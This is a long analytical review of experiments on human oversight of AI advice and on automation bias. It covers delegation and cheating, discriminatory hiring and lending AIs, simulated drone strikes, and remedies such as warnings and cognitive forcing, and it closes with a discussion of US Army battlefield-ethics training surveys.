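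In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview about the research, Köbis places part of the responsibility on users who knowingly or subtly encourage unethical behaviour. The interview also recommends interfaces that make it harder for users to avoid responsibility by using the machine. For example, the dial could display the false reports it was about to produce and ask the user to confirm them.

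### Generosity

Delegation can also affect how people treat each other when nobody is lying. The NYU Engelberg Center's *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* describes an experiment in which people decided how much money to give to someone else and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved it gave significantly less. People with a generous disposition were more likely to involve the AI than selfish people, so a tendency for selfish people to choose it does not seem to explain the difference. The pattern fits the idea that people use a machine to avoid feeling bad about keeping the money, since those who wouldn't feel bad have no need of it.

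By contrast, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) reports that delegation encouraged cooperation in a game in which everyone risks losing their money unless the group contributes enough. The two results are compatible because contributing in the group game also protects the player's own money, which makes an agent that reliably contributes useful, whereas a person dividing money with someone else loses whatever they give away. The same paper cites work by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person. Those people were cheating a machine, while Köbis and colleagues studied people who used one to cheat others, so an operator might behave well in one situation and badly in the other.

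### Overseers of hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals prevent a machine from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. Then 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals from the same countries each chose between two applicants 12 times. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The human-resources staff earned more if the people they hired had done more sums, and the bankers earned more if their borrowers had repaid more.

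About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had. With the generic AI, the screen also showed plus and minus signs next to an applicant's gender and nationality, so the discrimination was easy to see. The experiment tested whether the professionals followed the norm that gender and nationality should not decide who gets a job or loan, whatever the AI recommends.

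A single choice cannot show that someone broke this norm, because the applicants also differed in other ways. The researchers therefore estimated how much being a woman or an Italian changed an applicant's chance of selection after accounting for age, education, income and interview score. This estimate measures discrimination by a group of professionals but cannot show which of them discriminated.

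The professionals made little use of either AI. Even when an AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. But a weak influence on each choice can still change the overall result. Without an AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and, according to the 2024 paper, turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The longer report on the same experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), is less consistent. One passage says that the generic AI reduced discrimination against men, and the report describes a full reversal most clearly among male professionals. The generic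 AI also reduced Italians' chances of selection.

Before choosing, the professionals had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. Only 17 percent said gender was irrelevant to them, and only 10 percent said nationality was. They tended to prefer applicants from their own country. These preferences predicted their choices about equally strongly with the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. German professionals, for example, continued to favour Germans when they used the fair AI. The AI's bias seems to have added to people's own bias without strengthening or weakening it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people followed the generic AI more when it shared their preferences. That is hard to reconcile with this result, because personal preferences should then have mattered more with that AI than without it. However, the 2025 report finds that an AI that favoured men influenced male professionals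 more than female ones, so the evidence on this point is mixed.

Ignoring the AI didn't make the professionals money either. According to the report, bankers would have got back about 120 points for every 100 lent if they had followed the generic AI, and 115 with the fair one. They got back between 107 and 110 in all three groups, no better than choosing at random. The researchers had trained the models on these same applicants, so the models would probably do less well with new ones. The bankers with the generic AI therefore gave up most of the profit they could have made by following it, and its bias still affected their decisions.

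The professionals also rated the two AIs as equally fair, although the researchers had told them that one could lead them to discriminate. How much they said they relied on the AI was unrelated to how much they actually relied on it. An employer would learn as little from these answers as from the Greek teachers' stated distrust of AI.

### When the employer wants something else

The experiment did not vary the employer's rules, so its evidence on organisational norms comes from interviews with 13 participants who volunteered afterwards. Gaudeul and colleagues report that the interviewees generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy. One banking employee said that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people". Most did not know whether their company had any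 organised way of preventing discrimination by AI, and interviewees asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are, but the interviews suggest that an operator who is neither prejudiced nor deceived by the machine may still accept a discriminatory recommendation because they think the company wants it. A further experiment could test this by giving a random half of the professionals a written policy telling them to override any recommendation based on gender or nationality. If that half made fairer choices, the fault would lie at least partly with employers who have no such policy.

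### Simulated drone strikes

Psychologists have also used simulations to study decisions to kill. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants controlled an imaginary armed drone. The Engineer, a trade magazine, reports that they briefly saw eight photographs of targets, each marked as friend or foe. They then had to decide quickly whether to strike individual targets, and an AI gave a second opinion. The researchers told them that the AI could be wrong, but not that its advice was random. According to the Houston Herald, 135 people took part in one experiment and 423 in another, with similar results.

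The norm was not to kill someone who is not an enemy, and the researchers scored each choice against the mark on the original photograph. UC Merced, Holbrook's university, reports that participants' first choices were right about 70 percent of the time, but their final choices, made after the AI's advice, were right only about 50 percent of the time. Random advice reduces accuracy because someone who is usually right has more right answers to change than wrong ones to correct. The Engineer reports that two-thirds of participants let the AI influence them. If the AI disagreed half the time, and those two-thirds switched every time it did, accuracy would have fallen only to about 57 percent. The reported drop is larger, so either the AI disagreed more often, people switched more readily when they had been right, or the published figures are imprecise.

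The participants may have been reasonable to follow the advice, since they were unsure of their memory and could not have known that the advice was worthless. These results also do not show that a human colleague's advice would have changed fewer minds.

An army should worry more that people fired at all when the machine's advice contradicted their own judgement. Overall accuracy doesn't capture this, because killing a friend and sparing an enemy count as equal mistakes. Suppose half the targets are friends, and an operator's first judgement is right 70 percent of the time for both friends and enemies. If he strikes only when the machine's random advice is also "enemy", he kills 15 percent of friends instead of 30 percent, and hits 35 percent of enemies instead of 70 percent. He kills half as many friends, but his accuracy falls to 60 percent, so an army that scored operators on accuracy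 alone would mark him down for his caution. A test of the norm should therefore separately count the people whom participants first chose to spare and then killed on the machine's advice.

### Feeling responsible

An operator may act differently when working with a machine because the decision no longer feels like their own. Psychologists call the feeling of causing one's actions and their effects the "sense of agency". They can measure it directly by asking people how much control they felt, or indirectly by asking them to estimate the time between an action and its result. People tend to underestimate this interval when the action is voluntary, so a longer estimate may indicate a weaker sense of agency.

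In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino, Caspar and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI's "moral behavior" affects both what military cadets decide and how far they feel that the decision is theirs. The cadets played drone operators on a battlefield and decided whether to attack, given the enemies present and the risk of collateral damage. The norm that they should not attack if the harm to civilians would be excessive is closer to the law of war than the norm in Holbrook's simulation.

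That norm is harder to score, because reasonable officers can disagree about how much risk to civilians a target justifies. Researchers can avoid deciding which answer is right by measuring how much cadets' decisions change when the AI behaves differently. The experiment included one kind of trial that posed a moral problem and two that did not. If an AI changes decisions in all three, cadets may just be using it to assess the battlefield, but if it changes only decisions in the moral trials, it is probably affecting how they weigh civilian lives.

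Feeling in control is different from feeling responsible. An operator might know that they pressed the button and still blame the machine for the death because it picked the target. The experiment on sharing money measured responsibility directly, and people who attributed more of it to the AI were also more likely to involve the AI. The experiment did not establish which came first, since people who have handed over a decision have a reason to say afterwards that the machine was responsible. Neither feeling determines who is actually responsible. An employer should care about these feelings mainly if operators who feel less responsible also check less, and testing that would require measuring the errors operators catch as well as how they feel.

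### Small payments and imaginary victims

These experiments may have little bearing on real wrongdoing. Participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating at dice, and the drone strikes were not real. An accountant who falsifies a return may gain thousands but could also go to prison, so higher stakes might make people behave either better or worse.

Köbis and colleagues reply that the die-roll task predicts conduct elsewhere, citing research in which people who cheated at it were also more likely to dodge fares, misbehave at school or use deceptive sales practices. This is good evidence that the task identifies people who are inclined to cheat, but weaker evidence about the effect of a dial, because it does not show how much a change of interface would alter their behaviour when a job is at risk.

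Some of the victims were also real. Undeclared income in the tax study meant less money for the Red Cross, and applicants in the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment could receive a wage of about €4.30 if hired. The victims in the drone experiments were imaginary, although the researchers first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a strike. UC Merced reports that, in interviews and surveys afterwards, participants seemed to have taken their decisions seriously. That is some reassurance, but the hiring experiment showed that people's accounts of their own decisions can be a poor guide to how they made them.

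The best argument for these tasks is that no other method could separate the causes of misconduct. In a company's records, managers who give a system a vague profit target will differ in other ways from those who write detailed rules. They may face tougher competition or a more demanding boss, and either could explain why their systems break the law more often. Köbis and colleagues removed such differences by assigning the instructions at random. It would be unethical to randomly assign real job applicants to a discriminatory AI, or to give random advice to people deciding on real missile strikes.

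The direction of an effect is more likely than its size to carry over to real work. The appeal of vague goals may be stronger in a company than in the experiment, because a written instruction to falsify a report could be used as evidence in court. The drone result is harder to apply to an army. Soldiers are trained in ethics and rules of engagement, and they may be able to check a target against other intelligence, whereas the participants had only a brief look at a photograph. But an operator who must approve a target every few seconds has little more to base the decision on than the participants had.

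## Trials of training, warnings and decision procedures

An employer whose operators accept a machine's mistakes can train them, warn them, change what the screen shows, or change the order of steps in their work. Researchers have tested all of these remedies, mostly on doctors and students. Most of the trials measured acceptance of wrong advice far better than rejection of right advice, so few can show whether a remedy helps people rely on the machine when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

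### AI literacy training

AI literacy training should give operators a reason to check a machine's output and some idea of where to look for errors. A physician who has learned that a language model can describe a wrong diagnosis fluently might go back to the patient's notes before accepting the model's diagnosis.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's group ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the physicians got error-free recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate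 errors in three of the six cases.

Three other physicians, who did not know the participants' groups, scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9 percent with error-free advice and 73.3 percent with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a 95 percent interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The participants' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice.

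These averages understate the harm from bad advice, because half the cases in the flawed group came with good advice. If physicians in that group did as well as their colleagues on the three unaltered cases, they got only about 62 percent of the altered ones right. That would be a steep fall, although it would also mean that they usually reached the right diagnosis despite the bad advice.

So trained physicians remain vulnerable, but the trial can't show whether the training helped, because everybody had it. Untrained physicians might have lost 28 points to the same errors, in which case the training halved the damage, or 14, in which case it did nothing. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign physicians to training or no training, give some of each group flawed advice, and compare how far the two groups' scores fell. An untrained group would also show whether training makes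 physicians reject good advice. In this trial, the leading diagnosis was wrong in 9.5 percent of cases with error-free advice, but there is no untrained group to compare that figure with.

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, tried a much shorter course with 185 second-year medical students. The students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. With the chatbot, 65 students became more accurate and 26 less accurate. This study also had no untrained group. Students who improved and students who got worse both reported more influence from the AI than students whose accuracy did not change. Hayden and colleagues take this as a sign that students could not tell helpful influence from harmful. But the students rated how much the AI influenced them, not whether it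 helped, so a student who knew the AI had led them to a worse answer would have given the same rating.

### West Point cadets and civilians

The US Military Academy at West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, so comparing them with civilians might show what such an education achieves. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets the aircraft-identification task that Horowitz and Kahn had earlier used in nine countries. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was their own side's or the enemy's. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

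In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 percent of trials.

Those percentages appear to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent. The civilians' rate is still about twice the cadets', but both rates are about twice the original percentages.

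The rejection rates are harder to interpret. The published figures for cadets and civilians are nearly identical, but they do not show that the two groups were equally averse to good advice. The researchers counted correct advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, so someone who had given the right answer from the start seems to count as having rejected the advice. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly and civilians 52 percent. If their first answers in the main task were right as often as in practice, and half the advice was correct, then cadets refused correct advice that contradicted them about half the time, and civilians about four times in five. The real rates may well differ, since the main task was harder than the practice.

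The comparison also can't show that training made the cadets more resistant to bad advice. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, when chatbots were far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of a participant's first answer, but such knowledge may well affect whether they then trust an AI's advice.

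The difference in skill matters most. With only two possible answers, a score of 52 percent is hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The cadets had better reason to keep their own answers, whatever they thought of AI. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and the gap remained, but five practice aircraft are a rough measure of skill. Cadets also changed their answers about as often after a human analyst's advice as after an AI's, which confidence in their own eyesight would explain at least as well as lessons about AI.

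Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers said the adviser had been extensively tested as when they said it was still being tested, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response does look like good judgement about sources, since it is sensible to give more weight to a tested system, although the descriptions in this experiment had no connection with whether the advice was right.

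West Point could test its AI instruction by giving it to a randomly chosen half of a class a term early and running the experiment before the other half received it. Both halves would have the same lessons in battlefield ethics.

### Warnings

A warning is the simplest remedy, and the experiments in Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, suggest that it can do more than raise people's suspicion of everything. Participants played clinicians classifying tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease, depending on whether dark or light cells were in the majority. An AI labelled 60 samples for them, getting 50 right and mislabelling the ten in which one particular colour had a narrow majority of 60 to 40. The participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI, which showed whether they had picked up its bias.

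In the first experiment, each of 175 students was told that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80 percent were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second, 198 people recruited online read that AI can reduce human error, and about half also read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes.

| Message before the task | Errors on the samples that the AI mislabelled | Errors on the same type of sample, without the AI |
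|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 2: AI can reduce human error | About 30% | About 28% |
| Experiment 2: the same, plus a warning | About 17% | About 14% |

The warnings did not noticeably increase errors on samples that the AI had labelled correctly. Error rates on those were between 1 and 2 percent in every group. The warned participants therefore seem to have become better at telling right labels from wrong ones (a higher d′ in signal detection theory), not just more willing to object. This is probably because participants who doubted a label could usually resolve the doubt by looking at the cells. When a radiologist doubts an AI's reading of an ambiguous scan, a second look may not resolve the doubt, in which case the same warning could just lead to more overrides.

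Vicente and Matute recommend telling users about a system's errors instead of its accuracy. Their evidence for giving a warning is stronger than their evidence for that wording. In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" group did not differ significantly from the "80% correct" group, and it differed significantly from the group given no information only in the second half of the AI-assisted task.

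At the end of that experiment, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. Those who had been told nothing about its accuracy gave the best estimate, 22 percent against a true figure of about 17, yet they had made the most errors by following it. Some may have worked out the error rate only towards the end, but the result gives reason to doubt that operators who know a system is fallible will act on that knowledge.

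The protection was also incomplete. After the AI was removed, participants in the second experiment classified some samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. Their answers matched the AI's earlier bias 59 percent of the time if they had read the warning and 66 percent if they had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a third experiment, people with an AI, even those who had read the warning, made more errors than a group who never had one, so the warning was a poor substitute for a better system.

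Participants in the second experiment read the message once and finished in about 14 minutes. A caseworker who sees the same sentence every morning for a year will probably stop reading it, and none of the experiments tested that.

### Accuracy reminders and traffic lights

Users can't tell from a general warning which outputs to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried to supply that information with a nudge, a change in presentation that steers people without forbidding anything. In their trial, 72 physicians with AI training (at least ten hours, according to the trial's registration) each assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

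A random half of the physicians also saw the nudge, which consisted of a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a red, amber or green light. The researchers had calculated each rating by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9).

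The benefit could therefore be anything from trivial to large. Because the physicians got both parts, the trial also can't show which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, since a benchmark score is the same for every patient and can't help a physician decide which three recommendations are wrong. The overall score doesn't separate errors that physicians caught from good advice that they rejected. If a light turned red on a sound recommendation, some physicians may have missed a correct diagnosis as a result.

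Besides nudging the physician, the light gives a second opinion from three other machines. A physician who drops a recommendation because the light is red may be thinking harder about the case, or may be deferring to the light instead. Either response would raise the score in this trial, but only thinking harder would be safe when the light is wrong.

The light is most likely to be wrong when all the models make the same mistake. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if it does not fail on the same cases for the same reasons as the first. In this trial, the researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the other models were not especially likely to make them too. But in practice, if a rare disease looks like a common one and every model was trained mostly on the common one, all of them may endorse the wrong diagnosis, and the physician will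 see a green light beside it. The next trial should use errors that ChatGPT makes on its own.

### Answering before the machine does

Cognitive forcing is meant to interrupt people's habit of trusting a machine's general record instead of examining each recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of it online. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each with one that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI correctly identified the ingredient to replace in 75 percent of meals. Some participants had to click a button to see its suggestion, some gave their own answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. The researchers compared these participants with people who saw the suggestion and an explanation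 immediately, and with people who had no AI.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed its suggestion | 64% | 48% | – |
| AI wrong: chose correctly | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| All meals: chose correctly | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing undid a little under half of the damage the AI's mistakes had caused. The three procedures did not differ significantly from one another.

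But accuracy over all the meals barely changed. People did much better on the quarter of meals that the AI got wrong, so they must have done somewhat worse on the rest. The averages imply that their accuracy on the rest fell from about 72 to 67 percent, though this estimate is rough and the fall may be partly chance. If the fall is real, forcing would lower overall accuracy when the AI is better. With an AI that was wrong on 5 percent of meals instead of 25, the same people would get about 69 percent right without forcing and 65 percent with it.

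People also tended to dislike and distrust the designs that protected them best, so an employer should expect complaints. Forcing helped everyone with the easier step of spotting which ingredient to remove. The full task also required choosing the best replacement, and there forcing significantly improved performance on the AI's mistakes only among people who enjoy mentally demanding work.

Forcing people to answer before they saw the AI's answer did not help in a medical trial. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 participants, whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They had read that the AI was 96 percent accurate, but its accuracy fell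 from 90 percent in the first ten recordings to 60, then 50, then zero. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others listened first, recorded their own answer and their confidence in it, and could revise the answer after seeing the AI's.

Participants' final accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Overall, answering before seeing the AI's answer made no difference. In the last block, however, participants who answered first were correct on 52 percent of recordings, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, the two groups agreed with it on 48 and 35 percent of recordings, respectively.

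The reversal may be due to chance. With 24 people in each group and widely scattered scores, the 95 percent interval for the difference in the last block runs from about 27 points worse to 2 points better. This is reasonable evidence against a large benefit in those conditions, but weak evidence of harm.

Participants' unaided accuracy did not decline as the AI got worse, so those who answered first had often done the thinking that forcing is meant to produce, reached the right answer, and then abandoned it. Their confidence in their first answers fell over the session, sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that disagreements with the AI led people to question themselves instead of the machine.

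This was not foolish, given what they had read. If a physician working alone is right 75 percent of the time and an AI 96 percent, with independent errors, the AI will be right in about eight disagreements out of nine. But the 96 percent no longer held. In the last block, the researchers had deliberately mismatched the sound and the picture of each recording, yet only six of the 48 participants mentioned a decline in the system's reliability without prompting, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

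This probably explains much of the difference from the meals. Someone who thinks for a moment about a plate of food can see that the AI has overlooked the rice, however accurate the AI is said to be. A faint heart murmur leaves more room for doubt, so physicians have less reason to stick with their own answer. The comparisons also differed, since Buçinca and colleagues compared forcing with a suggestion that came with an explanation, while the AI for heart sounds gave only its verdict and pictures of the sound.

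Other research on the order of answers is divided. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department (DBMI), describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI's help. Both laypeople and physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer before forming their own. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Schlicker and colleagues, however, found that experience made no difference to their results, which is evidence against attributing the heart-sound trial's results to too many novices. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with an AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing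 failed to reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

An employer should therefore expect forcing to work best where the operator can settle the question by looking again. A call screener who writes down what the caller alleged before seeing the risk score can check the score against those notes. For harder judgements, the operator also needs current information about how well the machine is performing.

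Collecting physicians' answers before they see the AI's can help provide that information. If the physician in the example works with an AI that is right 96 percent of the time, the two will disagree on about 27 percent of recordings. If the AI's accuracy drops to 50 percent, they will disagree on half. One physician might attribute the increase to a bad week, but a hospital that collected first answers from 20 physicians would notice it quickly. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunction. They add that regular practice at independent diagnosis may help preserve the physician's skill, though it takes extra time.

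### Practising with failures and answering for accuracy

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested whether people are more careful with an automated aid after seeing it fail. Participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid get a diagnosis wrong, while the others only heard that this could happen. Those who had seen a failure later checked more of the evidence before accepting a diagnosis, though they still did not check everything they should have.

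More checking is encouraging, but it doesn't necessarily mean fewer wrong decisions. The physicians in the heart-sound trial examined the evidence and still deferred. Practice with failures should help operators who don't check the evidence more than those who check it and then defer.

Showing trainees a system's errors may also make them too wary, because some people turn against a system once they have seen it err. For this reason, Vicente and Matute kept the AI's errors out of the first ten samples in their own experiments. An employer could reduce the risk by including plenty of cases in which the machine is right and the trainee is tempted to overrule it, and by giving feedback both when trainees accept a wrong answer and when they overrule a right one.

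Accountability works on motivation rather than knowledge, since people who expect to explain a decision have a reason to collect evidence that would support it. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) reused the simulated flight task from their earlier experiment and made some students accountable for their performance. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than students who were not accountable for anything.

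This seems at odds with the annotation experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Having to explain a decision to another person may motivate operators more than a small payment does. It also requires them to give reasons, which they can find only by looking at the case, whereas operators offered a bonus can still guess that the machine is right.

It also matters what people have to answer for. A benefits office that questions staff about the number of files they close gives them a reason to approve the machine's recommendations quickly. If it asks for an explanation only when somebody overrides the machine, approving becomes the safe choice, as it was for the Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged overrides. A fairer procedure would sample both approvals and overrides and ask staff to explain each. However, the same students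 did not have careers at stake, as doctors and officials do, and fear of blame might push real operators towards whichever decision is easiest to defend.

### The remedies compared

In the table, "wrong acceptance" means following bad advice and "wrong rejection" means refusing good advice. The evidence ratings reflect how well each trial isolates the remedy's effect and how closely its task resembles real work.

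| Remedy | Effect on wrong acceptance | Effect on wrong rejection | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI literacy training | Unknown; trained physicians still scored 14 points lower when half the advice was flawed | Unknown | Very weak: no trial compared trained people with similar untrained people |
| Military education that includes AI | Lower among cadets (8.3%) than civilians (18.2%), but training may not be the cause | Unclear; the published rates seem to include people who already agreed with the advice | Weak: cadets and civilians differed in selection, survey date and skill |
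| Warning that the AI makes errors | Fell from about 30% to between 13% and 17% | Little change, at 1% to 2% | Moderate: randomised experiments, but with an invented disease and easily visible answers |
| Accuracy reminder with a traffic light | Probably lower; overall scores rose by 7.6 points | Not measured separately | Moderate for planted errors, weak for an AI's own errors |
| Cognitive forcing | Fell from 64% to 48% with meals; no improvement with heart sounds | Possibly a small increase with meals | Mixed: randomised trials disagree |
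| Practice with machine failures | People checked more; the effect on their decisions is less certain | Could increase if trainees see too many failures | Weak: a laboratory simulation |
| Accountability for accuracy | Lower among students | Unknown | Weak to moderate: a randomised experiment, but with no careers at stake |

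## Field surveys of ethical conduct before and after training

Most of those trials lasted minutes or hours, and nobody suffered from the participants' mistakes. Armies have tried to find out whether people keep to ethical rules during months of real danger, mainly by asking them. The US Army surveyed soldiers in Iraq in 2006 and 2007, and the results led to a training programme that military doctors then evaluated. The soldiers were not working with AI, so the surveys did not measure automation bias. Their method is still relevant, because an employer who trains operators and then asks whether they behave better will face the same difficulties.

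### What the Army asked in 2006 and 2007

The first survey ran between 28 August and 3 October 2006, according to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008). Its main purpose was to assess the mental health of soldiers and marines in Iraq and the care available to them. It was the first of the annual surveys to include ethics, according to Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*. The Sun Journal reported that 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines answered.

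The Army asked soldiers about specific acts and whether they would report a member of their own unit for various offences. Of these soldiers, 13 percent said they had damaged private property and 6 percent said they had hit or kicked a non-combatant "when it was not necessary". Only 36 percent said they would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant. *Battlefield ethics training* (Thompson and Jetly, 2014) reports that about 80 percent of the troops had been trained in how to treat non-combatants, but about a quarter of those had still met situations in which they did not know what to do.

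The U.S. Army repeated the survey in the autumn of 2007. *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008) reports that soldiers rated their ethics training as significantly more adequate than soldiers had a year earlier. However, they described their own conduct in much the same way, apart from a decline in "modifying" the rules of engagement, which govern when soldiers may use force. An employer who judges a course by asking participants whether it was adequate could therefore wrongly conclude that it improved their conduct.

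### Discussing film scenes with their own leaders

The general commanding the division in central Iraq then ordered ethics training for everyone under him. The division's psychiatrist led the design team, which included a lawyer and a chaplain. Soldiers had complained that PowerPoint briefings did not work and said they wanted to hear from their own leaders. Senior leaders therefore taught their immediate subordinates, who taught theirs, until the training reached every soldier.

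Each session lasted 60 to 90 minutes and followed a script built around film clips. One clip, from *Platoon*, showed soldiers searching a village just after a fight, and the group discussed how to cope with stress, how much force was justified, and warning signs such as cursing and destroying property for no reason. A clip from *Black Hawk Down* raised the problem of deciding whether a child is a combatant. In the part on reporting offences, leaders explained that investigations can also confirm that soldiers acted properly.

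Warner and colleagues evaluated the training in one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers during a 15-month tour. For the "before" figures, they used the answers of 397 of its soldiers to the 2007 survey, which they date to three to four months into the tour. The training took place in the seventh and eighth months. Three to four months later, the researchers randomly selected 500 soldiers, of whom 421 completed an anonymous questionnaire and left it in a locked box. The two samples were drawn separately from the brigade, so Thompson and Jetly are wrong to describe the study as comparing the same soldiers.

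| Soldiers' answers | All Iraq, 2006 | All Iraq, 2007 | Brigade before training | Brigade after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 37% | 34% | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36% | 34% | 36.0% | 58.9% |
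| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 44% | 41% | 41.6% | 64.4% |

The number of soldiers who admitted hitting or kicking, the most serious act they were asked to admit, fell from 24 before the training to 14 after it, but the change was not statistically significant. The share who had faced an ethical situation without knowing how to respond fell from 30.0 to 11.2 percent.

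Soldiers also said less often that they had seen a comrade mistreat somebody. Before the training, 34 soldiers said they had witnessed this and 20 said they had stopped a comrade from doing it. After the training, 12 reported each. The two groups of 12 may not be the same people, and the numbers are very small, but they are weak evidence that soldiers had become more willing to intervene.

### Whether the training caused the change

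Chance is unlikely to explain the fall in property damage. If the soldiers' answers were independent of one another, the 95 percent interval for the fall runs from about 4.6 to 12.6 percentage points. Refusals are also unlikely to explain it. The true rate among the 500 selected soldiers could have stayed at 13.6 percent only if 47 of the 79 who did not take part had damaged property. If the brigade had started with unusually bad results, they might have improved without any training, but it did not.

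But Warner and colleagues had no untrained comparison group, so anything else that changed between the two surveys could have contributed. Every brigade in the division received the training, so a comparison group would have had to come from another division.

The surveys may also have covered different lengths of time. Soldiers answered about their whole tour to date in the first survey and about the previous three months in the second. Warner and colleagues date the first survey to August 2007, but the U.S. Army dates it to between 2 September and 23 October, when the brigade could have been in Iraq for up to five months. If soldiers damaged property at a steady rate, 13.6 percent over five months is equivalent to about 8.4 percent over three, and the fall would be 3.4 points instead of 8.6. The correction would be smaller if the first survey covered only four months, or if the same few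 soldiers did most of the damage.

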